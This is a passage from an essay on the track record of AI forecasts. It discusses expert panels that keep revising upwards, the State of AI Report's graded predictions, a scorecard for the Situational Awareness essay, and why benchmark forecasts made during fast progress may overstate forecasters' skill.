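Judgement helped most when forecasters used it to adjust a trend for a stated reason. Steinhardt listed likely improvements in training, and Cotra allowed for the possibility that progress had recently sped up. Both did better than forecasters who thought a test was too hard or assumed that the latest method would yield no further gains. Simon and Hinton were forecasting five to twenty years ahead about jobs for which nobody was measuring progress, so they had to rely on judgement alone.

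Forecasters' revisions can also reveal a bias before the outcome is known. People with unbiased forecasts should revise them upwards about as often as downwards. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), based on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact in 2040 within nine months. One upward revision could easily be a response to real news. If the panel keeps revising upwards, its forecasts are probably still too low.

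### Which forecasts people remember

Lists of famous forecasts can't show how often forecasts come true, because they contain too many spectacular failures, along with some spectacular successes. People still quote Hinton's forecast about radiologists because he was eminent and confident but turned out to be wrong, whereas hardly anyone will quote the forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, which was off by less than a percentage point.

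Complete records of predictions are more useful than famous failures. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That 48% hit rate is far better than the famous failures suggest. But judging skill from it requires knowing how bold the predictions were, since anyone can score close to 100% by predicting only what is nearly certain.

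Grades for a single long forecast are harder to interpret. In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI as capable as people by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade. Half of the predictions had no verdict after two years, and the three on track could still fail.

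Even the complete records cover few independent tests. Most of the benchmark forecasts date from 2021 or later, when AI was improving quickly, so anyone who habitually guessed high would have looked skilful. Scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey all rose partly because reasoning models spread, so forecasting all five well is less impressive than making five good forecasts in different decades. No one has yet graded a large set of benchmark forecasts through a period when AI progress slowed.
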